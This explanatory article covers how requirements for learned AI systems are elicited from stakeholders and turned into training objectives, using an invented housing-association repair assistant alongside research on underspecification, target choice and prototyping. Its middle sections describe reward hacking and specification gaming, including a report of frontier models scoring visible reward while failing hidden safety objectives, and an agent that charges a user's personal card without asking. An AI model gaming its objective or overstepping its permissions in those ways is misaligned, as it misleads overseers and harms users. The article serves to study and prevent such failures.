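# Specifying objectives for learned AI systems from stakeholder intent, using prototypes and mock-ups

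## What stands between a stakeholder's intent and a learned system's behaviour

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include speech recognisers, spam filters and the language models behind chatbots. Training adjusts the system in many small steps to maximise or minimise a quantity called its *objective*. The people who want the system rarely state an objective. They describe a problem, sketch a screen, show how they do the job now or approve a sample, and a developer has to derive the objective from that.

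A *stakeholder* is anyone who commissions, uses, operates or is affected by the system. *Intent* is what a stakeholder wants the system to do, including what they have not put into words. *Elicitation* is the process of learning that intent from them.

### Why a specification has no direct hold on a learned system

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Kästner's textbook on products with machine-learning components, compares two functions. The first computes tax deductions from a person's income and expenses. Its description points to the relevant part of the US tax code, so a developer can implement it without understanding the rest of the product. The second returns the text spoken in an audio file, and the chapter gives no specification beyond that one-line description. Developers use machine learning for this task because nobody can write out which output is right for every possible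 recording. For the same reason, a tester can't show that the function is correct, only that it works well enough, on average, on some sample of cases.

In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) describe a shift "from coding to training". They interviewed only four data scientists, but it is hard to dispute their main conclusion that whoever writes the requirements for a learned system has to understand how developers measure its performance.

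A programmer turns an ordinary program's specification into instructions, but a learned system's specification can act only through the data, the objective and the training procedure. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) takes up Kästner's view that a trained model is itself a specification based on training data, so its behaviour can be wrong even when the learning algorithm has no bug. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats the sample data as an "inductive requirements specification" and proposes to judge it by coverage, meaning how much of the written requirements the samples exercise. If a written rule gives gas leaks top priority and no sample contains a gas leak, coverage of that rule is zero. Coverage cannot be measured for requirements that were never written down.

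A wireframe, a line drawing of a product's screens, shows engineers clearly what to build when the product is traditional software. *Developing AI Products Part 3*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that wireframes fail for AI products, which need a statement of acceptable operating conditions and the performance required under each. For example, a wireframe can show where an "urgent" label sits on the screen, but not which cases should get one.

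A developer can instruct a large language model in plain English (a prompt) without further training, but the model may not meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products). They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, then checked the outputs against the full set. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list grew.

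These were models of 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably infer unstated requirements better. But a model's earlier training still determines how it fills gaps in a prompt, and the stakeholder has no say in that. One minor update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text, a requirement it had previously met without being asked.

### An invented example

A hypothetical housing association, which lets homes to tenants and maintains them, wants an assistant that ranks repair requests by urgency and drafts replies. Tenants want quick repairs and a date they can rely on. Repair staff want dangerous jobs ranked first and no second trips for parts they could have brought the first time. The manager wants fewer complaints. These wishes are usually compatible, but they conflict when a tenant with a dripping tap has complained three times and a tenant with a damp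 bedroom has written once.

The association has no written rules for urgency, but it does have *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of the task done as it should be. They cover 40 requests that experienced staff handled in one winter. Each record holds the tenant's message, its position in the queue and the reply. Nearly all the urgent requests concern heating. The staff had a reason for each position, such as a newborn in the flat or a frost forecast, but they didn't record these reasons.

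### Four links from intent to behaviour

An artefact expresses what stakeholders want, a developer derives an objective from it, and the system learns its behaviour from that objective. The artefact may be a *written specification*, which describes in words or formal notation what the system must do, or a set of demonstrations. It may also be a *mock-up*, a non-working picture or sample of what the system would look like or produce, or a *prototype*, a working or partly working version that developers build to learn from. Mock-ups and prototypes differ in *fidelity*, which is how closely they match the finished system in looks or behaviour.

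A three-part forerunner comes from researchers at DeepMind, whose scheme Analytics India Magazine summarises as an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). It pays to split the blueprint in two, because stakeholders look at the artefact while training responds only to the objective, and the two can differ without anyone noticing. Each link can lose or distort what came before it:

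1. *Intent* may be half-formed or may miss the need behind it; as Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, observe, users may not know exactly what they want until they see what a system produces. The invented manager asks for a better ranking because complaints are rising, though the complaints may come from late deliveries of parts, which no ranking will fix.
2. *The artefact* holds only what people thought to say, draw or record, so the newborn and the frost forecast drop out. It also carries things that nobody meant to express, as the 40 requests carry the season in which they arrived.
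3. *The objective* has to stand for the whole artefact in one quantity, and whatever that quantity leaves out has no effect on training. In choosing it the developer also decides, perhaps unawares, how much a tenant's wish counts against the manager's.
4. *The learned behaviour* follows a *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses what to do in each situation, and many policies can score equally well on the training cases. Which one training produces depends partly on accidents such as random starting values, and the difference may appear only in cases that the data lacked.

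Information lost early in the chain is hard to recover later. If the records omit the staff's reasons, a developer cannot write a formula that recovers them with certainty from the records alone. Somebody has to go back and ask the staff, or the system's earlier training has to fill the gap by luck.

The objective can sometimes be a simple count, such as the number of days until a repair. Often, though, no ready-made count captures what stakeholders want, such as a considerate reply. Developers may then train a *reward model* on human judgements to score behaviour, and use its score as the objective. Or they may write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading an output.

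### Names for what goes wrong

*Underdetermination* means that several different objectives fit the same evidence equally well. In the invented example, "heating first" and "danger to health first" would put the 40 winter requests in nearly the same order, and the records give no reason to prefer one over the other.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the counterpart in trained models, which they called underspecification. They compared models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that starts training, and that scored about equally well on ordinary test data. The models behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs the researchers designed to probe particular behaviour. This happened in medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, among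 other fields. A good average score on familiar cases therefore shows little about which of the possible rules a system has learned.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. By July the invented association's tenants are writing about window locks, wasps and a smell of burning from the fuse box. An assistant that had learned "danger to health first" would cope with this shift. The shift does harm when the learned rule rests on a correlation that held only in the training setting. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) makes this point in arguing that developers should state what they know about causes before they choose data. It also reports that recent surveys still count specifying training data as an open problem.

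*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, even though its training objective was right on the training cases. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. The prompt gave Gopher, an early large language model, ten sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for both values and then answers. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" and, once told, answered 8. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had learned to ask before answering. The prompt also instructed it to give the value once it knew all the variables, but the ten uniform dialogues had more influence than that instruction. In the invented example, an assistant with this fault would rank a lukewarm radiator above the burning fuse box in July, and would attach a courteous,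 well-written reply to each.

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the objective in a way that its designers did not want. Suppose the invented association rewards replies after which the tenant does not write again within seven days. "An engineer will contact you in ten days" scores very well. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply the first formal definition. Write $R$ for the true reward, which measures what the designers want, and $\tilde R$ for the proxy that training uses. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward to expect from policy $\pi$. The proxy is *unhackable* if a gain on it can never mean a loss on the true reward, so that for any two policies

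$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_R(\pi') \geq J_R(\pi).$$

They prove that, across all policies that may choose among actions at random, two genuinely different reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives training nothing to improve, so no useful proxy for intent is safe across every possible policy. This is a worst-case result, because a real training run reaches only some policies, and a flawed proxy can work well among those.

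Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation need different fixes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes reward hacking, which it calls specification gaming, to an incorrect specification, and goal misgeneralisation to one that leaves too much open. An incorrect objective has to be changed, while a correct but incomplete one needs further cases where the rival goals lead to different behaviour. Both failures have persisted as models have improved. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models still earn high visible reward in simple test environments while failing hidden safety objectives.

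### What people have to agree on

In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) divide agreement between a person and an AI system into three parts. Their example is a user who types "Write a TODO app" to a coding assistant. *Specification alignment* is agreement on what to produce. The assistant proposes an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items, and the user confirms or corrects that interpretation. *Process alignment* is agreement on how to produce it, such as which code libraries to use. For *evaluation alignment*, the user needs a way to verify that the app does what they asked, perhaps by running it in an isolated test environment, and ideally a way to understand the code as well.

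A system can satisfy one of these and fail another. Long and Chilton describe an agent that books a suitable flight but, finding the company's payment account expired, charges the user's personal card without asking. The agent achieves the requested outcome by a method the user did not request. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a model that gives correct answers its users cannot verify, a failure that no truthfulness score would reveal.

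Deriving an objective from intent is mostly specification alignment, but it happens before training and with a developer between the stakeholder and the system. Terry and colleagues instead consider a user who corrects a finished system during use, and they largely set aside specification gaming. They allow that a system may sensibly act first and settle the meaning afterwards, provided that mistakes are minor and reversible. A misunderstanding is more serious when it shapes training. A user can rephrase a request in seconds, whereas a wrong training objective may require new data and another training run and, in the invented example, leave tenants waiting in the wrong order for some weeks. Mock-ups and prototypes are attempts to expose such mistakes early, when they are easier to correct.

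The other two kinds of agreement still matter. "Heating first" and "danger first" give almost the same results on the winter requests, so stakeholders who looked only at those results would approve either. A question about method, such as what the assistant based its ranking on, could distinguish the two. Checking is also difficult because a pleasant draft reply doesn't show a manager whether the ranking behind it was sound. People's criteria also change as they judge more outputs, which is called *criteria drift*, so approvals given early and late in a session may not rest on the same test.

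Terry and colleagues mostly assume one user and one system, but note that when several people are involved, they must also agree with each other. The invented association has three groups with different wishes, but the 40 records reflect only the staff's wishes, because staff did the ranking and no tenants took part.

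## Asking stakeholders what they want

In the first round of elicitation, a team decides who counts as a stakeholder, interviews them, collects past cases and complaints, writes down the goal, and chooses a measurable quantity to represent it. A poor choice of quantity can undo careful work on the earlier steps.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

The people a system affects are easy to overlook because they may neither pay for it nor operate it. In a 2020 *Nature* comment, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus argue that developers should build predictive algorithms with the people those algorithms are likely to affect. These people know the history behind the data and can advise on hard ethical questions. Kusner and Loftus cite Kristian Lum, a statistician who studies the algorithms behind bail decisions. She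 invited people who had faced such decisions to speak at academic conferences, and closer collaboration followed, including a 2018 tutorial on pre-trial detention. Kusner and Loftus also propose a rotating panel of stakeholders to investigate how algorithmic decisions affect people, but they don't test whether a panel would change a system.

A practical way to list the stakeholders is to follow one case from beginning to end and note everyone who handles it or waits for it. In the invented housing association, a repair request goes from a tenant to whoever reads the inbox, then to a repair worker, perhaps to an outside contractor, and finally to the manager who answers for the result. Other stakeholders are missing from the inbox, such as the neighbour below a leaking bathroom, tenants who phone because they find writing difficult, and tenants who stopped reporting faults because nothing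 happened. Somebody has to go and find them, for example by knocking on doors in a block that sends unusually few requests.

### Interviews, past cases and complaints

Experts often can't state a rule they apply easily. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turned vague goals into something a model could predict. One, who worked on animal diseases, found that vets couldn't define diabetes in a dog but could judge whether a particular dog had it. So the data scientist wrote a rule for each disease, searched the clinical notes with a vet for animals it misclassified, and revised it. This took 20 to 30 rounds, and the data scientist accepted that 10% of cases would remain mislabelled. Another participant, who worked on essay scoring, gave former teachers printed essays and asked them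 why each had received its mark.

The invented association can do the same with its 40 winter records. An interviewer shows each record to the person who ranked it and asks why it ranked above the next one. The staff may then mention the newborn and the frost forecast if they still remember them, which is a reason to hold the interviews in spring, soon after the winter.

For cases the records don't cover, it helps to ask for a story. Guerdan and colleagues used directed storytelling, in which the interviewer first asks about one specific past project and then asks follow-up questions, such as whether the person ever felt unsure of a choice. A repair worker will probably reveal more when asked "Tell me about the last request you moved up the queue" than when asked "What makes a repair urgent?"

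Past cases and complaints can also be unrepresentative. A file of complaints covers only the tenants who complain. One of the fifteen data scientists was building a model to flag clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease. It predicted test results accurately, but doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone who came in. The team couldn't solve this problem and dropped the project.

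Dropping a project can be the right outcome of a first round. Kusner and Loftus warn that some problems require changing the institution, and that an algorithm would only hide them. If interviews in the invented association confirm that complaints rise when parts arrive late, the manager needs to improve her stock of parts before considering an assistant.

### Writing the goal down

Requirements engineers, who specialise in working out what a system has to do, separate three kinds of statement. *Requirements* ($R$) describe what stakeholders want to be true in the world. *Domain assumptions* ($D$) describe how the world is, whether or not anyone builds the system. The *specification* ($S$) describes what the system must do. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, take this division from Zave and Jackson and write the relation between the three as

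$$D, S \models R,$$

which means that wherever the assumptions hold, a system that meets the specification also delivers the requirements.

In the invented association, $R$ might be that no tenant comes to harm while waiting for a repair, and $S$ that the assistant puts every report of danger first. This works only if tenants mention the danger, an assumption $D$ that nobody would think to write down. A tenant may report that the boiler flame has turned yellow but leave out her headaches because she doesn't connect the two. Once the assumption is written down, a repair worker can point out that it is false, and the team can have the assistant ask about symptoms.

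Templates help with wording requirements. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) tried three of them on more than 1,200 sentences from 20 published descriptions of models and datasets. EARS supplies a few sentence patterns, such as one for events and one for unwanted behaviour. An event sentence for the invented association would be "When a message reports a smell of gas, the assistant shall put the request first and show the emergency number." Rupp's template allows finer conditions, with separate forms for "if", "as soon as" and "as long as". Volere adds fields for each requirement's rationale, acceptance criteria and originator. EARS and Rupp's template held much of the relevant information, but only Volere had room for the details that engineers need to fit a model into a larger product.

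The researchers also found it hard to agree on which sentences stated a requirement. In a first check, two of them disputed 19 of 325 and 35 of 317 requirements that the third had extracted. After they wrote down shared criteria, the disputes in a fresh sample fell to 10 and 17 out of 331. Interviews are less tidy than the finished documents they used, so a team working from transcripts should expect more disagreement. Volere's originator field was often left empty because the documents didn't say who wanted each requirement. A team that interviews stakeholders can fill it in, and will need it when two requirements conflict.

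### Why the choice of quantity matters

A model's *target variable* is the quantity it learns to predict. The best-known demonstration of the effects of choosing a convenient target is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to select patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

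Two substitutions made the algorithm's target differ from the programme's purpose. Health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the programme, so the health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most. Databases do not record need directly either, so the developers used the future cost of a patient's care as a proxy.

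Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. They also had medical records and insurance claims, so they could compare each score with the patient's health and cost separately. If $Y$ is the outcome of interest and $R$ now stands for the risk score, the algorithm is free of this kind of bias when

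$$E[Y \mid R, \text{white}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}],$$

that is, when patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race.

The hospital's system automatically identified patients for enrolment in extra help if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients were in worse health than white patients, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

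Cost was a poor stand-in for need because Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. On average, Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Even equal spending could hide unequal need. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, more of the money for Black patients went on emergencies, such as complications of diabetes. Black patients in the sample made almost twice as many emergency visits as white patients, and fewer outpatient visits.

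The algorithm could therefore predict its target well and still rank patients wrongly. More data of the same kind, or a better learning method, would only have improved its predictions of cost. Changing what it predicts does help. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary of the study, notes that the bias shrinks considerably when the model accounts for health status as well as spending.

The invented association could make a similar mistake by choosing the number of messages a tenant sends about a fault as its target. This number is easy to collect but can misrepresent urgency, because some tenants write three times about a tap while others, afraid of annoying the landlord, write only once about a damp bedroom. The team can check for this with the hospital test. It takes requests that the draft ranking treats as equally urgent, sends an inspector to a sample of the homes, and compares the dangers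 found among frequent and infrequent writers. If the infrequent writers live with worse faults at the same score, the target is measuring willingness to complain.

### How data scientists choose a target

Statisticians in the social sciences usually define a concept and then collect data to measure it, whereas data scientists mostly start with data collected for another purpose. Passi and Barocas (2019), whose study Guerdan and colleagues summarise, followed a corporate data science team for eighteen months. The team kept reformulating its prediction task as it learned which data existed and which outcomes a model could predict. Passi and Barocas describe the result as a negotiated translation between the company's goals and a concrete task.

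In the fifteen interviews, participants weighed five things in these negotiations: validity (whether the target measures the concept they care about), how well a model can predict the target, how simple it is, what resources it takes to obtain and maintain, and whether it carries over to other sites. They held some of these more firmly than others. One participant would not proceed with a project unless the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure of prediction, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Validity had no such threshold, even though it is the criterion that protects the stakeholders' intent, and participants often relaxed it to save effort or keep the model simple. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive performance, unlike validity, can be reduced to one number.

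Accepting less than ideal data is sometimes reasonable. A participant who built a maths tutoring platform refused to give pupils more tests just to get better data, because testing takes time from lessons and little depended on the model. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and described their own projects, so the study can show that these trade-offs happen but not how often.

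Guerdan and colleagues identify five strategies that data scientists use when a first target disappoints. The last column applies them to the invented association.

| Strategy | A case from the interviews | The invented association |
|---|---|---|
| *Piggybacking*: adopt a choice that others made for a similar task | An essay-scoring team borrowed the field's usual accuracy measure. The model almost never gave the top mark, and some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts to get it. | Copy another landlord's urgency categories |
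| *Composing*: combine several outcomes into one | Grades below what a student's test scores predicted stood for a poor "work ethic". | Add up danger, days waited and number of messages |
| *Swapping*: replace the outcome with another | A team changed from heart to kidney complications of diabetes because the heart outcome was hard to predict. | Predict repair cost, since danger is harder to predict |
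| *Bridging*: use a cheap measure and check it against a trusted one where that exists | Performance in an early software lesson stood for reading ability, after a check against test scores from a few schools. | Use staff rankings and check them against inspections of a few homes |
| *Refining*: adjust the definition case by case | The data scientist and the vet amended disease rules over 20 to 30 rounds. | Amend "dangerous" whenever staff find a request in the wrong place |

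Swapping is risky for stakeholders because the developer may change what the system is for to get a model that performs well. The diabetes researcher accepted this because the project only had to demonstrate a prediction method, but would have been stricter in a clinic. Bridging is the safest of the five strategies for the invented association, because inspections can reveal when the staff's rankings don't match the actual danger. Whichever strategy a developer uses, they should tell stakeholders about the change, because stakeholders are unlikely to notice it in the finished product.

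A quick way to test a proposed measure is to ask what could change it without changing what people care about. When Guerdan and colleagues suggested length of hospital stay as a measure of how ill a patient is, one participant pointed out that a person may spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff. In the invented association, days until repair has the same defect, since it rises whenever a plumber goes on holiday.

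### Using failures to find missing requirements

Interviews reach only what people think to mention. REAL, the framework that Bennaceur and colleagues published in June 2026, uses a system's failures to find the rest. Its name stands for "Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail". Stakeholders state initial goals, developers build a first version, and the team then repeats three steps:

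1. *Identify.* The team searches for situations in which the system violates a requirement. It sets aside spurious failures, which arise in situations that the system was never meant to handle, and keeps the valid ones.
2. *Analyse.* It groups the valid failures into *obstacles*, general conditions that prevent a goal from being met.
3. *Mitigate.* It changes the specification, the requirement or the stated assumptions, and tests again. A change to the specification may affect the training data, the model or the software around the model.

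The researchers tried this on a simulated car that had to brake for pedestrians. A learned detector looked for people in the camera image, and ordinary code applied the brakes. The detector was required to always detect a pedestrian. A program varied the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, along with the weather, and searched for scenes in which the car failed. The detector consistently missed children, who appear small in the image, and did badly in 50% fog, which the researchers considered plausible enough to count as a valid failure. They took failures in extreme fog as a sign that the assumptions needed a limit on visibility.

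They then compared repairs. A larger detector raised a standard accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55 but took 7.22 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.62 for the smaller one. The researchers attribute continued late braking at short distances to this delay, but a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra time, so the delay alone seems an unlikely cause. Training the small detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of children reduced collisions in the previously failing scenes from 100% to zero in normal weather and raised successful braking in fog from zero to 100%. Training it on 50 hand-labelled failures made almost no difference. Changing the braking rule without retraining the detector also helped a great deal. When the car began to slow at 30% confidence and braked fully above 85%, it hit a child in 2 of 25 runs.

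The last repair narrowed the requirement "always detect a pedestrian" by stating limits on visibility and giving a weaker guarantee of braking when the detector is unsure. Developers can't make this change on their own authority, because it determines how much risk pedestrians bear in fog. REAL adds something to ordinary testing here, because with ordinary testing alone, developers would have found that the detector missed children and recorded this as a defect in the model.

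The evidence for the framework is still slight. No real stakeholders took part, so the researchers supplied the goals and judged the failures themselves. They didn't compare REAL with another process, and they acknowledge that the improvements come from familiar repair techniques. The fog experiment that first exposed the problem had five runs for each type of pedestrian.

A team can use the idea before it has built anything, because the existing way of working has failures too. In the invented association, each complaint is a candidate failure. If a tenant waited nine days with a burning smell from the fuse box, the team asks whether the rule was wrong, someone failed to follow it, or nobody had imagined the case. A complaint about noise from a neighbouring building that the association doesn't own would be spurious, but the written assumptions should still mention it so that the assistant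 can redirect the tenant.

### Interviews led by a language model

Interviewing several hundred tenants takes more time than most teams have. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, proposed letting a language model ask the questions, a method they called *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. They describe good elicitation as a trade-off between effort and agreement. Let $f$ be the person's own judgement of each case, $s$ the record of what the person wrote or answered, and $\hat f(s)$ the predictor that results from it. $C(s)$ is the cost to the person in time and mental effort. $A$ measures how far the predictor's judgements are from the person's own. The aim is to minimise, on average over people,

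$$\alpha \, C(s) + \beta \, A\big(f, \hat f(s)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much a minute of someone's time counts against a wrong prediction. The researchers call $A$ "alignment", but in this formula it is a distance, so smaller is better. Their system did not optimise the formula directly. They fixed the cost at five minutes per person and compared how well different methods predicted the person's judgements.

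They tested three kinds of question. In the first, the model invents a case for the person to label, such as an article on fusion cooking that the person would or wouldn't read. In the second, it asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health. In the third, it asks an open question, such as what hobbies the person has and why. Each new question depends on the answers so far, whereas a written description allows no follow-up. *Active learning*, an older technique in which an algorithm picks examples for a person to label, also adapts to the answers, but it usually draws the examples from a fixed pool and accepts only labels.

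The experiment had 388 participants and covered three domains: which online articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Each participant used one method in one domain. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions, then read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each of a set of new cases. The person judged the same cases independently. The score was the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, compared with its estimate before any questions. A second score also rewarded methods that improved the estimate sooner.

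GATE did better than a description written by the participant in 6 of 10 settings on the first score and 7 of 10 on the second. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three domains, although the bread domain had too few participants to rule out chance. For articles, GATE also did significantly better than ordinary labelling and active learning, and open questions did best. Participants generally found GATE no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

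By those counts, GATE failed to beat a written paragraph in four settings on the first score and three on the second. In the bread domain, no version was significantly better than writing. For email addresses, only the invented cases gave a significant improvement over asking nothing. The paper shows the size of the gains in charts but doesn't state it in the text, so the counts are its clearest summary. The gains were smaller and more variable on a more conventional classification score.

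The results on written descriptions may stay relevant longer than the comparison. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with a participant's own description than without one. This may have been noise, but some people contradicted themselves. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3, then lowered it to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For the bread question, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

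The study is an early one, and a current model would probably ask better questions than GPT-4 did in 2023. Asking has since become part of how assistants work. For example, the one that Terry and colleagues describe proposes an interpretation and lets the user correct it. Other methods calculate which question would be most useful before asking it. Better questions don't remove the human limits, since a person who has never thought about .edu addresses can't describe a view on them until somebody shows them one.

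For the invented association, the results suggest that concrete questions would work better than a box marked "Tell us what matters to you". A tenant could spend five minutes comparing invented pairs of repairs, such as a broken lift in a block with a wheelchair user and a flat with no hot water. The model should not answer in the tenant's place. Li and colleagues also had a language model play described people as simulated participants. Their answers reproduced the human pattern for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question, which is the closest of the three to ranking other people's repairs.

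GATE also leaves open how to choose one objective for people who want different things. This problem doesn't arise in recommending articles. Li and colleagues learned each person's preferences separately, so two people with different tastes could get different recommendations. The tenants of the invented association share one queue, so a single ordering has to serve all of them.

### When stakeholders disagree

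Training can bury a disagreement without anyone intending it. Suppose that the invented association asks for urgency ratings from 1 to 5. The staff give the dripping tap with three complaints a 1, and the manager gives it a 5. Both give a broken cupboard hinge a 3. Developers commonly penalise numerical predictions by the square of the error, so the best prediction $x$ for the tap minimises

$$(1-x)^2 + (5-x)^2,$$

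which gives $x = 3$. The tap and the hinge now look identical to the system, although everyone agrees about the hinge and nobody thinks that the tap deserves a 3.

The balance of the data also affects how much influence each group has. If the training set holds 40 ratings from staff and 5 from tenants, and each rating counts equally, the staff have eight times the tenants' influence, even though nobody chose that ratio. The weights in a composed target contain the same kind of hidden decision.

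The team should therefore label every rating with the group that gave it, and look for cases that divide people before combining the ratings. Li and colleagues used *entropy* to measure how much their participants differed. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 1 bit when they split evenly. Their questions averaged 0.77 bits, which corresponds to a split between about 3:1 and 4:1. The hypothetical association could discuss the test questions with the highest entropy. It should also compare the groups, because a split among tenants calls for a different conversation from one between tenants and staff.

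Some disagreements disappear once people talk. Staff may rank the damp bedroom low because they don't know that a child with asthma sleeps there. The manager may use "urgent" to mean overdue while the staff use it to mean dangerous. Using separate fields for danger and days waited removes that conflict. Peng and colleagues roughly halved their own disputes by writing down shared definitions.

Other disagreements are real conflicts of interest, and the team has to settle who decides them, preferably before anyone knows which answer the system will favour. The team has little evidence to guide this choice. Kusner and Loftus propose their panel to investigate impacts, without saying whether it should make the final decision, and Bennaceur and colleagues leave negotiation between stakeholders to future studies.

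In the invented association, qualified repair staff could decide what counts as dangerous, since they know which faults injure people. The manager could decide how to trade waiting time against cost, because she answers for the budget. A rotating panel of tenants would see a log of these decisions and could require her to reconsider one and reply in writing. Tenants would also decide what makes a promised date reliable, such as whether "Tuesday" is enough or they need a two-hour slot.

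For the tap and the bedroom, the log might record that the manager wanted repeated complaints to move a request up the ranking, that staff objected because this would push dangerous jobs down, and that tenants were divided. The manager decides that repeated messages will not change the ranking, but a tenant who writes a second time will get a phone call within one working day, with a date for the repair. The entry gives her name and a date for reviewing the decision after the first prototype, since people's criteria often change once they see outputs.

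## Building a prototype or mock-up of a system that learns

After interviews, a team has written goals and a record of who decided what. The next step is to give stakeholders something to look at or try. A prototype meant to answer every question takes nearly as long to build as the product, so the team first has to choose the question it most needs answered.

### Choosing what the prototype should answer

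Designers commonly sort the questions a prototype can answer into three groups. *Role* covers what the system would do for people and where it would fit into their work. *Look and feel* covers what they would see, hear and touch. *Implementation* covers how the system would work technically. A prototype can be crude in every respect that doesn't affect the answer. For example, a weighted pizza box can stand in for a portable computer if the designer only wants to know whether an architect can carry it around a building site.

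In the invented housing association, the main question about role is whether the assistant should set the order of repairs or only flag dangerous requests and leave the order to staff. Two short written stories about a repair worker's morning are enough to start that discussion. A question about look and feel is whether the worker can see, on a phone in a van, why a request is at the top. A drawing on a phone-sized card is enough to explore this. The hardest question about implementation is whether any model can recognise danger from messages that often don't mention it. To answer this, the team needs real messages and a working model, but it doesn't need a screen because a spreadsheet can hold the results.

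In a learned system, the results of testing an implementation often limit the role the system can have. If a test shows that the model misses one danger in ten, the hypothetical association may decide to let the assistant move requests up the list but never down. It makes sense to run that test early, before the manager becomes attached to a role that no model can fill.

The team should also tell its audience which question it still needs to answer. Otherwise, staff who see a spreadsheet of predicted dangers may spend the meeting discussing its formatting.

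### How finished it should be, and how long it should last

Researchers disagree about how much a prototype's fidelity helps. Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006), in *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, cite several earlier studies in which rough and polished prototypes produced comparable usability data. Kolthoff (2026), in the doctoral thesis *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, says that high-fidelity interface prototypes let stakeholders give better feedback but take more time and money.

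Both claims can be true because they concern different tasks. A pencil drawing is enough for someone to spot a confusing menu, but they have to read a reply's actual words to judge whether it sounds considerate. The team can therefore set the fidelity of each part separately. For the invented assistant, the screen can stay rough while the order of the requests and the wording of the replies are as realistic as possible.

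A team also has to decide whether to discard the prototype after learning what they needed from it (a *throwaway* prototype) or develop it into the product (an *evolutionary* one). With ordinary software this decision is mainly about code, but a prototype of a learned system also leaves behind sample outputs, ratings and prompts, which can end up in the training data even after the team discards the code. If somebody wrote ten replies in an afternoon to fill a mock-up, a developer may later mistake them for demonstrations of how staff should write. The team can prevent this by labelling such material when they create it.

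### One version or several

Tohidi and colleagues tested whether people judge a design differently when they see alternatives. They drew three paper prototypes of a touch-screen thermostat with identical functions. One used round dials, another drop-down lists, and the third timelines with sliders. The participants were 48 students and recent graduates. Twelve people tried each design alone, and the other 12 tried all three in varying order. Everybody carried out the same four tasks, such as setting a programme for a holiday, then rated what they had used on twelve ten-point scales. The researchers averaged the first eleven ratings into a score and left out the twelfth, which rated overall usability.

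| Design | Mean rating when seen alone | Mean rating when seen with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Dials | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines | 7.92 | 6.89 |

The drops for the dials and the timelines were statistically significant, but the drop for the lists just missed significance. The lists also overtook the dials by a small margin. None of the 36 people who saw one design rejected it, but three of the 12 who saw all of them rejected one without being asked.

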